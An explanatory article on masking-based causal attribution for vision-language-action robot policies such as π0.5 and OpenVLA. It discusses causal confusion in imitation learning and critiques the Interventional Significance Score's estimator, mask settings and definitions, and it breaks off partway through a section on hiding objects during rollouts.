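# Causal attribution by masking in vision-language-action robot policies

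## Robot policies and the problem of spurious visual cues

Causal attribution by masking is a method for finding which parts of a camera image a robot's control software depends on. A researcher hides a region of the image, runs the software again on the altered image, and records how much the predicted movement changes. If hiding the cup changes the movement a lot and hiding the wall barely changes it, that is evidence the software was using the cup.

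A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", to robot actions. Engineers usually take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Some of the resulting policies can tidy a kitchen the robot has never been in. But a policy can also choose the right action by relying on a spurious cue, such as a shadow or a patch of wall. A spurious cue is a visual feature that accompanied the right action in training but is not a reason for it. This reliance is hard to notice while the cue and the right action keep occurring together. It can cause failures under distribution shift, when the policy's inputs differ from those it learned from.

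### From pictures to movements

VLAs differ considerably in how they produce an action, which matters when measuring how much an action has changed. π0.5 and OpenVLA, for example, use very different methods.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from Physical Intelligence that controls a two-armed robot on wheels. The robot has four cameras, one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist. The network first reads all four images, the robot's joint positions and the overall instruction, and writes a short subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate". It then predicts movements from that subtask, rather than the original instruction, together with the joint positions and the forward and wrist images. A misleading object can therefore change the subtask, or distort the movement even when the subtask is sensible.

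The policy outputs an action chunk, the short sequence of future actions it predicts in one inference. For π0.5, a chunk holds 50 actions, each a list of 18 or 19 numbers. The robot receives commands 50 times a second, so a full chunk covers about one second of motion.

The network produces these numbers by flow matching, a technique that turns random noise into data in small steps. In training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk $a$ and random noise $\omega$ of the same shape and blends them:

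$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

The network takes the blend and the images as input and learns to predict the difference $\omega - a$, which indicates the direction towards the demonstrated actions. At run time there is no demonstrated chunk, so the network starts from pure noise and moves towards an action in ten steps. Different noise can produce a different chunk from the same images, so any comparison of actions before and after hiding part of an image has to keep the noise fixed or average over it.

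*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-source policy of the same name with seven billion parameters. At each time step, the policy receives one colour image and one instruction, with no memory of earlier frames (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). It outputs seven tokens, the units in which a language model writes text: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper (*SCALE*, 2026). To turn continuous movements into tokens, OpenVLA's developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of each dimension in the training data into 256 equal bins, then replaced the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with these bins. The network generates the seven tokens one at a time, each depending on the ones before it, so a change to the image that alters the first token can affect the other six through that token.

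### Why a good fit to the demonstrations proves little

Both policies learn mainly by imitation learning. People steer robots through tasks, software records what the cameras saw and what the robot did, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded actions. Black and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, $o_t$ the images and joint positions at time $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ the demonstrated chunk. In words: make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, given what the robot saw. The formula has no term for why the demonstrator acted that way.

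Fitting the training data more closely can improve a policy's performance. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 demonstrations for 27 passes, and its performance on real robots kept rising until it predicted more than 95% of its training action tokens correctly. But two policies can fit the data equally well while relying on different evidence.

In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a person teaching a robot to pick up a coffee cup, with a bowl beside the cup in every demonstration. The demonstrations cannot show whether the robot should go to the cup or to a spot beside the bowl, and Dai and colleagues prove this for a simple linear policy. In a scaled-down version, $c$ is the cup's position and $b$ is the bowl's, each measured from its own average, so $b = c$ throughout training. The policy moves the gripper to $w_1 c + w_2 b$. The right weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2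 = 0$, but any pair that adds up to 1 has zero training error. When many weights fit equally well, the standard least-squares method picks the smallest, which here are one half each. If the bowl then moves 20 centimetres to the left and the cup stays where it is, the gripper lands 10 centimetres from the cup.

More generally, let $[X\,Y]$ be the table of all the robot states and images in the training set, and let $W^*$ be the demonstrator's true weights. Training can return $W^* + V$ for any $V$ with $[X\,Y]V = 0$. $V$ doesn't affect the policy's actions as long as the correlation holds, but it produces wrong actions as soon as the correlation breaks. More demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place don't rule out $V$, because they contain the same correlation.

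A real VLA is not linear, and in a large dataset the bowl will sometimes be somewhere else. The instruction also names the cup, and a network trained on web images may already recognize cups to some degree. The proof therefore shows that the data can leave undetermined whether a policy relies on the cup or the bowl, but it does not establish which one a particular VLA relies on.

Dai and colleagues also tested for the confusion on a real robot arm. In the 20 training demonstrations of a picking task, the cup stood in the centre or on the right of the table, always with the bowl in front of it. In the 16 test arrangements, the cup could be anywhere and the bowl had moved. Their method, in which the teacher marks the relevant objects during training, did better than two alternatives. One alternative, which received segmented images of the relevant object, succeeded in fewer than 15% of trials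 on every task.

The bowl may not explain all of that, because the test also put the cup in places where the robot had not seen it before, and Dai and colleagues suspect that an object detector hurt the weakest method by losing track of objects once the gripper touched them. To isolate the bowl's effect, a test would have to move or hide only the bowl.

### The brake light

The problem is older than VLAs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks that learn to drive by imitating a human. Network A learns from images of the windshield and the dashboard, and network B learns from the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the human driver's behaviour well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. The light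 is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking very well in the recordings. In this kind of failure, called causal confusion, the learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

De Haan and colleagues used the car only as an illustration. Their experiments used five standard control problems: MountainCar (push a car out of a valley), Hopper (make a one-legged simulated robot hop) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained an expert for each by reinforcement learning and recorded its demonstrations. Then they added a nuisance variable, meaning an input that the expert's action does not depend on. This was the expert's previous action, which in most control problems is a good guess at the next one. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added it to the list of input numbers without telling the learner its position. In the Atari games, it appeared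 as a small white number in the corner of the screen. They also trained a second set of policies with the same architecture and demonstrations but without the previous action. For these, they replaced it with random noise in the list of numbers and left the game screens unchanged.

All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. In deployment, the policies that weren't given the previous action as a hint approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Those given the hint needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the hint had lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward. The previous action in deployment is the policy's own, not the expert's usually sound one as in the demonstrations, so a policy that copies it keeps repeating its own mistakes.

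They found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' published results on driving in a near-photorealistic video game. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions.

De Haan and colleagues tested whether statistical analysis of the recordings could identify the nuisance variable in MountainCar, and found that it could not. Two of the three inputs were true causes of the expert's action, and the third was the planted nuisance. The causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the nuisance shared 0.654. After conditioning on the previous state and action, these values fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so low that a standard causal discovery procedure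 would have concluded that none of the inputs was a cause. When each state follows almost deterministically from the last, the recordings contain too little independent variation to tell the variables apart.

So they intervened. With $n$ input variables, each either a cause of the expert's action or not, there are $2^n$ candidate causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to cover all of them by switching a random subset of the inputs off at each training step and telling the network which ones were off. That yields a policy for every graph. (Hiding random subsets comes back, for a different purpose, in the masking methods for VLAs.) Then they looked for the right graph in either of two ways:

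- Run the policies and watch the reward. The procedure picks a graph, lets its policy play one episode, records the total reward, and fits a linear model of which switched-on variables go with high reward. Later picks favour the graphs that look good so far.
- Ask the expert. The procedure collects the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and keeps the graph whose policy agrees best with the answers.

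In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for tens of episodes identified the true causes and brought performance close to that of policies that had never seen the hint. Expert queries closed part of the gap with far fewer questions than DAgger, a method that repeatedly asks the expert for corrections. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Running the policies then matched the hint-free baseline on Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confused policy in Enduro, but expert queries did not work in these games.

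That compression step is a weak point in applying the method to camera images, because the search assumes that each variable represents one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together by a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. A camera pixel also mixes the effects of object, lighting and viewpoint. De Haan and colleagues also say that they had validated the method only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

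### Seeing, setting, and asking what would have been

The brake light also helps distinguish observation from intervention, terms that the literature on VLAs uses loosely. An observation is a record of what occurred together. In the recordings, the light was on when the driver braked. An intervention means setting something by force and seeing what follows. If we wire the light to a switch and turn it on, the driver does not brake, because the switch has cut the light's usual connection to the pedal. De Haan and colleagues write this as $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of action $A$ when someone sets $X$ rather than just observing its value.

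A counterfactual concerns one particular occasion. The driver braked at this crossing with the light on. Would she have braked at that moment if the bulb had been dead? Nobody can replay the moment for a person, but it is easy to repeat a single inference of a neural network. One can feed in the same frame with some pixels changed, keep the instruction, joint positions and random noise the same, and compare the two action chunks. The result applies only to that inference. In a rollout, a full attempt at a task, each action changes what the cameras see next, so a small difference in the first second may vanish or may lead the robot to drop the cup. One has to run the rollout again to find out which happens.

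### Three different questions

Masking regions of an image shows which ones affect this policy's action. These can differ from the regions that a competent expert would use or that the task physically requires, which are often what people want to know.

In a simulated task from Dai and colleagues, the robot should open a drawer if a light bulb is on and move a sliding door if it is off. The drawer opens just as well with the bulb off, so the bulb is physically irrelevant, but an expert who ignored it would still be wrong half the time if the two cases were equally common. A trained policy may or may not use the bulb's state. By contrast, lifting a cup physically depends on its weight and on friction, which no camera shows directly.

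In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use separate notation for the learned policy and the expert policy, and they sort image regions into three groups: the robot's own arm and gripper, the task-relevant objects with the surfaces that support them, and everything else, which they call nuisance regions. They state that an expert's action depends only on the first two groups, so any dependence of the learned policy on the third is a mistake. This is reasonable for wall colours but less so elsewhere. They define nuisance regions as things that do not physically interact with the task, which, taken literally, makes the light bulb both a nuisance and a task-relevant object. They also count shadows as nuisance cues, but a gripper's shadow on the table is a decent guide to its height, and a person steering the arm from flat video might well use it.

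De Haan and colleagues used two search procedures. One queries the expert, which tests what the expert responds to, and the other runs the policies, which tests what earns reward. On the Atari games, querying the expert failed and running the policies worked. They explained this by saying that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. Neither procedure examines an already trained policy, which is usually what one has with a VLA.

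### Where researchers test this

Zhang and colleagues suspect that reliance on spurious cues is a primary reason VLAs fail under distribution shift. Testing this requires a set of tasks and a success rate, which is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. Two simulated benchmarks are relevant.

LIBERO is a collection of tabletop manipulation tasks with written instructions, in groups that vary the layout, the objects or the goal. A policy usually trains on demonstrations of the same tasks it is tested on, with modest changes in starting positions. Most spurious cues from training are still present in the test, so a policy can score highly while relying heavily on them.

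AGNOSTOS tests policies on tasks they have not trained on. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in the robot simulator RLBench with 18 training tasks, 13 new tasks that share some objects or movements with them, and 10 that share neither. This is a much harsher test, and its results are harder to interpret because a policy that fails at a wholly new task may have followed a spurious cue or may never have learned the movement.

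## Estimating influence with random masks

Hiding regions one at a time gives misleading results when two regions carry the same information. If a policy can get a cup's position from either of two cameras, hiding the cup in either view alone doesn't change the policy's actions. A researcher who tests the views one at a time will wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't use the cup's position.

Random masking avoids this problem by hiding many regions at once, in random combinations, and estimating each region's influence from all the runs together. Zhang and colleagues apply it to VLAs with their Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which is the average change in the predicted action over the random masks that hide a given region.

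### Atari screens and photographs

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, hid one place at a time. They studied networks that play Atari games from the screen and wanted to know which parts of the screen a network was using. Their procedure blends the current frame with a blurred copy of itself inside a small, soft-edged spot. In Pong, a spot over the ball smears it out, so the network can no longer tell exactly where the ball is. The score for a spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$ is

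$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is the original frame, $I'_{ij}$ is the frame with the spot blurred, and $\pi_u$ is the list of raw numbers that the network converts into a probability for each action. They computed the score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 spots on an 80 by 80 screen.

To test whether the maps could expose an agent that played well for the wrong reasons, they added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that indicated the action a strong player would choose. The cue was much like the one de Haan and colleagues later put in the corner of the screen. Control agents saw random values in the same place. After three million frames of training, every agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps clearly distinguished them in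 all three games. The maps also helped novices. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 48% picked the hint-trained agent as having the more robust strategy and 36% picked the control. After they saw the same videos with the maps, 26% picked the hint-trained agent and 58% picked the control.

One of their results is harder to interpret. While a strong Pong agent lined up its winning shot, the map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. They may be right, but the network also had a memory of earlier frames, and the test blurred only the latest one. As in the two-camera problem, the agent may have had another source for the hidden information, in this case its memory of where the ball had been a moment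 before.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used random masks instead. They wanted to explain image classifiers, such as one that reported a cow in a photograph of sheep (it had taken the black sheep for the cow). For a pixel $\lambda$, their score is

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\,],$$

where $f$ is the classifier's confidence in its label, $M$ is a random mask with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden, and $I \odot M$ is the image with the hidden pixels turned black. In words: average the confidence over the masks that leave the pixel visible. If confidence tends to be high whenever that pixel is visible, the pixel matters.

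Petsiuk and colleagues drew each mask on a 7×7 grid, enlarged it to the size of the image with smooth edges, and shifted it by a random number of pixels. Switching single pixels on and off can change a classifier's output in ways unrelated to what the picture shows. Combinations of 49 cells are also much easier to sample than combinations of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. They still used 4,000 masks per image for one classifier and 8,000 for another, and some of the maps were noisy. They compared their method with the one-at-a-time approach, which slides a 64-pixel square across the image. Their test removes pixels in order of importance and measures how fast the classifier's confidence falls. The random masks scored 0.108 and the sliding square 0.142, where lower is better.

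### The procedure for a robot policy

ISS has the blur and the squared change of the Atari method and the random masks of RISE, which Zhang and colleagues credit. They ran it on π0.5 with three cameras: one in front of the robot, one overhead and one on the wrist. For a single moment in an episode, the steps are:

1. Run the policy on the untouched images $V$ and store its action $a^*$.
2. Draw $N$ random masks on a 7×7 grid. Each cell stays visible with keep probability $p$, independently of the others. Enlarge the masks to the size of the image.
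3. For each mask $m_k$, build an image that is sharp where the mask is 1 and blurred where it is 0: $\tilde V_k = V \odot m_k + V^{\text{blur}} \odot (1 - m_k)$.
4. Run the policy on $\tilde V_k$ to get an action $\hat a_k$, and compute the squared change $\delta_k = \lVert \hat a_k - a^* \rVert^2$.
5. Add $\delta_k$ to the running total of every region that mask $k$ hid, and leave the other totals alone.
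6. After all $N$ masks, divide each total by $N(1-p)$, which is how many masks one expects to hide any given region.

ISS scores a region by how far the robot's action departs from a reference action when the region is hidden. This reverses RISE, which scores a pixel by the classifier's average confidence when the pixel is visible. ISS needs the reference action because a robot's action is a list of joint angles, with no confidence score to average.

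To save time, the procedure computes a map only at every $s$-th frame and linearly interpolates the maps for the frames in between. This is reasonable while the arm moves smoothly towards an object, but riskier around a grasp, because the maps miss any dependence that appears and disappears between two computed frames.

The published pseudocode also has a small flaw at the end of an episode. Suppose the episode has 100 frames and the stride is 8, so the last computed map is for frame 97. For the remaining frames, the pseudocode interpolates towards frame 100, whose map is still at its initial value of zero. The scores therefore fall to zero over the last three frames, which may be when the robot lets go of the cup. Any implementation that follows the pseudocode literally will have this flaw, though it is easy to avoid.

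### The case for calling it causal

In the demonstrations described by Dai and colleagues, the bowl always stood beside the cup, so the recordings could not separate their effects. Random masks can. Whether a mask hides the bowl depends on a random draw that has nothing to do with the cup, the lighting or anything else in the scene. The masks that hide the bowl and the masks that leave it visible therefore hide the cup equally often, on average. If the action changes more in the first group, by more than chance would explain, then hiding the bowl made the difference. A randomized drug trial rests on the same argument. (The two objects do have to fall in different cells of the grid. If the cup and the bowl share a cell, every mask treats them alike.)

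The procedure also works without access to the network's internals. It uses only input images and output actions, so it can be applied to policies as different as π0.5 and OpenVLA. Users don't have to decide beforehand which objects might matter, which helps when the policy may be responding to something unexpected, such as a shadow.

Zhang and colleagues add a statistical argument. Write $m_i = 0$ if a mask hides region $i$ and $m_i = 1$ if it does not, and write $L(m)$ for the squared change in action under mask $m$. The quantity they want is

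$$\Psi_i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(m) \mid m_i = 0\,],$$

the average change in action over all the masks that hide region $i$. The estimator is what steps 5 and 6 compute:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ISS}}_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - m_i^{(k)}\bigr)\, L\bigl(m^{(k)}\bigr).$$

The proof that it is unbiased takes one line. The product $(1-m_i)L$ is zero whenever the region is visible, so its expected value is the chance that the region is hidden times the average change when it is:

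$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\widehat{\mathrm{ISS}}_i\bigr] = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \cdot N \cdot (1-p)\cdot \mathbb{E}\,[\,L \mid m_i = 0\,] = \Psi_i .$$

Over many repetitions of the whole procedure with fresh masks, the scores would average out to $\Psi_i$. The score from a single run can still differ noticeably from $\Psi_i$.

The proof assumes that each region is either hidden or visible, but the enlarged masks have smooth edges, so a pixel near the border of a cell may be 40% blurred. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many such methods in one framework, notes that RISE has the same problem, since its score is the average output with the pixel included only if one ignores the enlargement step. For ISS, the score near a border becomes an average weighted towards the masks that blur the pixel most. This departure is mild and doesn't invalidate the causal argument. The proof also assumes that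 $L$ depends only on the mask, which holds for π0.5 only if every run starts from the same noise.

### A wall that does nothing still gets a score

A small example illustrates what $\Psi_i$ means. It has three regions: a gripper, a cup and a wall. Hiding the gripper adds 4 to the squared change, hiding the cup adds 2, and hiding the wall adds nothing. With $p = 0.5$, each region is hidden half the time.

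When a mask hides the gripper, the cup is visible in half the cases (total 4) and hidden in the other half (total 6), so the gripper's score is the average, 5. When a mask hides the cup, the total is 2 if the gripper is visible and 6 if it is hidden, so the cup scores 4. When a mask hides the wall, the gripper and the cup can each be visible or hidden, so the total is 0, 2, 4 or 6, and the wall scores 3.

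| Region | Average change when hidden (the ISS) | Average change when visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Cup | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Wall | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The scores are in the right order, but the wall scores 3 even though it has no effect on the policy. The values in the difference column match the true effects.

Zhang and colleagues know this and argue that it doesn't matter for ranking. They are right, and the result holds even when the effects don't add up neatly. The overall average change is a mixture of the hidden and visible cases,

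$$\mathbb{E}[L] = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid m_i = 0] + p\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid m_i = 1],$$

and rearranging gives

$$\Psi_i - \mathbb{E}[L] = p\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L \mid m_i = 0] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid m_i = 1]\bigr).$$

$\mathbb{E}[L]$ is the same for every region, so sorting regions by ISS or by the hidden-minus-visible difference gives the same order. In the example, $\mathbb{E}[L]$ is 3, which is also the wall's score.

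*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), whose comparison includes RISE and the blur method, uses the same kind of shortcut. It scores a patch by one minus the agent's value for its action after the change, rather than by the drop in that value. The two scores differ by a constant, which normalizing the maps removes.

If nobody removes the constant, it causes trouble for anything that uses the size of the scores. The wall above has 3 of the 12 points, a quarter of the total, for doing nothing. With more regions it gets worse. When effects add up, a region that contributes $w_i$ out of a total $W$ has

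$$\Psi_i = p\,w_i + (1-p)\,W .$$

Suppose one of the 49 cells accounts for the whole effect and $p = 0.3$. That cell scores $W$, and each of the 48 inert cells scores $0.7W$. On a heatmap that starts at zero, that cell is only 43% brighter than the others. About 97% of the total score belongs to cells that the policy ignores. So a summary such as the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR), the share of the highest-scoring regions that lies in nuisance regions, should use either the ranking or scores with the average subtracted.

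The constant also adds noise. With $p = 0.3$ and 100 masks, a cell is hidden 70 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Step 6 always divides by 70, so an inert cell that happens to be hidden 77 times scores about 10% higher than one hidden 70 times. A piece of wall that carries a tenth of the total effect has an expected score of $0.73W$, only 4% above an inert cell. With 100 masks, this noise can therefore hide a real but modest reliance on the wall.

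Averaging over an episode helps less than expected because the pseudocode draws its masks once, before the first frame, and reuses them throughout. Reusing the masks ensures that any difference between two frames' maps comes from the frames rather than the masks, but it also means that a cell hidden too often is too bright in every frame.

Zhang and colleagues considered dividing by the actual number of masks that hid the region, but rejected it as biased and more variable. Both objections seem misplaced here. However many masks hide region $i$, the change recorded under each has expected value $\Psi_i$, so their average does too. The average is undefined only if no mask hides the region, which has probability $0.3^{100}$ at $p = 0.3$ with 100 masks. It also varies less in the three-region example. With 100 masks, the standard error on the gripper's score of 5 is about 0.14 when dividing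 by the actual count and about 0.52 when dividing by the expected count. Subtracting the average change from every $\delta_k$ before summing would also remove most of the extra variability, and would bring the wall's score down to about zero.

### The same cup in two cameras

Random masks are useful when one region can substitute for another. The example above doesn't need them, because hiding the gripper, the cup and the wall one at a time gives 4, 2 and 0 in three masked runs, with no noise.

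Suppose the front and overhead cameras both show a cup, and the action changes by 4 only if both views of it are hidden. Hiding the cup in either view alone changes nothing. With random masks at $p = 0.5$, half the masks that hide the cup in the front view also hide it in the overhead view, so the average change over those masks is 2. The overhead view also scores 2 by the same calculation. A wall scores 1, because a quarter of all masks hide both views of the cup whether or not they hide the wall. Subtracting this baseline of 1 leaves each view of the cup with a score of 1 and the wall with 0, so random masks detect the influence of both views.

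This only works if the masks for the two cameras are independent. The pseudocode meets this condition because it puts all the cameras in a single list and makes a separate random draw for each part of the input. The implementation notes mention a 7×7 grid but don't say whether each camera gets its own. If all three cameras share a grid, the method still works when the cup falls in different cells in different views, but when it falls in the same cell in both views, every mask hides both or neither. Both cells then show a large effect, and the results don't reveal that the policy could have managed with one of them.

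The keep probability decides how well random masks pick up this kind of backup. Compare two policies. One changes its action by 4 only if both views are hidden, so either view is enough for it. The other needs both views and changes its action by 4 if either is hidden. The hidden-minus-visible difference for one view is $4(1-p)$ in the first case and $4p$ in the second:

| Keep probability | Either view is enough | Both views are needed |
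|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| close to 1 | close to 0 | close to 4 |

Heavy masking raises the estimated influence of cues that have a backup, while light masking raises that of cues the policy needs jointly. When almost everything stays visible, the random method approaches hiding one region at a time. With three cameras that each show the cup clearly enough, the first column becomes $4(1-p)^2$, which falls from 1.96 at $p = 0.3$ to 0.36 at $p = 0.7$.

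No single value of $p$ is correct, because $p$ determines how much of the rest of the image is missing when a region's influence is measured. Heavy masking is useful for finding out whether the policy uses the cup at all. Hiding only the bowl is better for finding out whether removing it from an otherwise normal kitchen would change the robot's next move. Heavy masking can also change the action simply because an image that is 70% blurred is unlike anything the policy saw in training.

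### One hundred masks and five seconds

Zhang and colleagues tried 50, 100, 150 and 200 masks, each with five values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5, on 500 episodes per setting. They chose $N = 100$ and $p = 0.3$ because this setting had the smallest average squared change in action, 0.0037.

It is odd to choose masks by how little they change the action, because a mask that never changed it would score best and reveal nothing. On the project page, Zhang and colleagues present the result as evidence that the masks do not disrupt the policy's ability to produce correct actions. That is a sensible goal, since a policy that fails under masking can't show what it normally relies on. A better criterion would be how closely the maps from two independent sets of masks agree, or how well the maps recover a planted cue like the hint pixels.

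Drawing more masks should make the average change more precise without moving it up or down. Yet at $p = 0.3$ the reported figure goes from 0.0055 with 50 masks to 0.0037 with 100 and 0.0053 with 200, and the stated errors are too small to explain these swings. Either the figure measures something other than the plain average change, or the error bars leave out a source of variation. The support for choosing 100 masks is therefore weak, and Petsiuk and colleagues used 40 to 80 times as many on a grid of the same size. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks looks robust. At the chosen setting, the squared change was 0.0010 on tasks the policy had trained on and 0.0064 on tasks it had not, so its actions were considerably more sensitive to masking on unfamiliar tasks.

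One ordinary inference took 0.079 seconds, and one map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long. The ratio is below 100 because the graphics processor handles the masked images in batches. The time grows in proportion to the number of masks, from 2.59 seconds for 50 to about 10.35 for 200, and does not depend on $p$. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the robot called the policy every 0.4 seconds, so a map takes roughly 13 times as long as the gap between two decisions. They therefore recommend the method for analysis after the fact. At the same speed, 4,000 masks would take about three and a half minutes per frame, which is slow but feasible for a researcher studying a single failure.

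They also argue that random masks take much less computation than exhaustive testing. The policy divides each camera image into 16×16 patches, so hiding one patch at a time in three views takes 768 runs, while their method takes 100. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 768 runs would map 16×16 patches and the 100 runs use a 7×7 grid. Hiding one cell of that grid at a time in three views takes 147 runs, so most of the saving comes from the coarser grid, which the one-at-a-time method could use too. The cup in two cameras is a better argument for random masks, because it involves hiding cells in combination. Testing every combination of 49 cells would take $2^{49}$ runs for a single view, so random sampling is the only practical way to learn anything about combinations in general.

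### Where the definition and the procedure part

Zhang and colleagues define ISS before they describe how to compute it, and the two do not match. The definition is

$$\mathrm{ISS}_i = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid X_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde X^{(i)}_t)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $X_t$ is the list of tokens the policy receives at time $t$, one for each image patch and each piece of the instruction, and $\tilde X^{(i)}_t$ is the same list with token $i$ replaced by an average token from the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart the policy's action distributions are for these two lists. The definition sums this divergence over an episode and averages the result over a dataset.

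The procedure uses a blur in the image instead of the average token, a squared difference instead of the divergence, and a separate map for each moment instead of a total over the episode. These are ordinary practical substitutions, but each needs its own justification. Three other differences change what the score means.

The formal definition hides a single token and leaves everything else in place, while the procedure hides a large part of the image at once. If a cup appears in two cameras, the definition gives each view a score of zero, because the other view still shows the cup. The procedure avoids this problem. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe the random version as an average over combinations of the other regions, $\Psi_i$, which is the better description to use. The procedure is also coarser than the definition. Each cell of the 7×7 grid covers about five image patches,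 so a patch's score is the score of a small neighbourhood that the masks hide together.

The appendix also describes ISS as the *rise* in the loss relative to a baseline, which would give the wall a score of zero. However, neither the estimator nor the pseudocode subtracts a baseline.

The appendix defines $L$ as the distance between the policy's action on the masked image and the "ground truth action" from the expert's trajectory, but the pseudocode measures the distance from the policy's own action on the untouched image. The two distances are the same if the policy always copies the expert exactly, but they can give opposite results if it relies on a spurious cue.

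In the earlier example, the policy lands 10 centimetres from the cup because someone moved the bowl. Suppose the policy reaches the cup when the bowl is blurred. The squared distance from the policy's own unmasked action is then 0 with the bowl visible and 100 with it hidden, so the bowl ranks as highly influential. The squared distance from the expert's action is 100 with the bowl visible and 0 with it hidden. Because hiding the bowl improves the policy's action, this second measure puts the bowl at the bottom of the ranking, and a map based on it would miss the influence the researcher is looking for.

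The version in the pseudocode is therefore better. It measures what this policy depends on, whether that dependence helps or hurts, and it works on any frame, including frames from a failed rollout where no expert action exists.

The paper uses $p$ inconsistently. In the pseudocode, $p$ is the chance that a region stays visible. The appendix calls it a retention probability, and the division by $N(1-p)$ makes sense only on that reading. But the section on choosing the settings calls $p$ a masking probability, and the results tables label it a mask ratio. With $p = 0.3$, about 34 of the 49 cells are hidden on the first reading and about 15 on the second.

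Most of the paper supports the first reading, in which $p$ is the chance of staying visible, but the figures in the table don't fit it well. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 would then hide less of the image, so the action should change less. Instead, the average change rose from 0.0048 to 0.0055 with 150 masks and from 0.0055 to 0.0066 with 200. With 100 masks, it fell and then rose again. These figures are slightly closer to what a mask ratio would produce, but they also vary with the number of masks when they shouldn't, so they are poor evidence for either reading.

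If the only error is in the divisor, the ranking doesn't change, because dividing by 70 when the masks hide each region 30 times shrinks every score by the same factor. But changing the amount of masking affects some cues differently from others. For a cup that either of two cameras can show, the signal is 2.8 under one reading of $p$ and 1.2 under the other, while for a cue that needs both views, these values are reversed. Two laboratories that both report "ISS with $p = 0.3$" could therefore get different maps from the same policy.

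The paper links to a public code repository. Anyone reusing ISS or comparing results with it should first check in the code which action is subtracted, whether 0.3 is the chance of keeping a cell or of hiding it, and whether each camera gets its own mask. Printing one mask and counting the visible cells is a quick way to test what the 0.3 means.

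## Hiding named objects while the robot acts

An ISS map describes a single inference, so it doesn't show whether the cup would have ended up in the sink. A more direct experiment is to pick an object by name, hide it in every frame of each rollout, and count how often the robot still completes the task. The drop in success rate measures how much the policy depends on seeing that object.

The best argument for hiding objects while the robot acts is that errors build up as it moves. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, froze the wrist camera of a simulated robot at the start of each attempt, so that π0.5 kept receiving the first image while the arm moved. For the first 20 steps, or one second, the policy's commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera (a median cosine similarity of 1.00, where 1 means the same direction). By steps 50 to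 79 the similarity was −0.10, and the robot failed all 150 attempts at one group of tasks. The frozen camera would have seemed harmless in a test that covered only the first second.

A drop in success from 96% to 8% is also easy to understand, and there is no need to choose how to measure the distance between two action chunks. If the mask covers the cup in every camera, the policy can't find it in another view.

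### Painting over the target, the gripper and the arm

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, ran this experiment on π0.5, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a descendant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. Their appendix adds a fourth and much smaller policy, X-VLA. They used four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each:

- LIBERO-Object: put a named grocery item in a basket.
- LIBERO-Spatial: find a bowl from a description of where it is, such as "on the stove", and put it on a plate.
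- LIBERO-Goal: reach varied goals, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on the stove.
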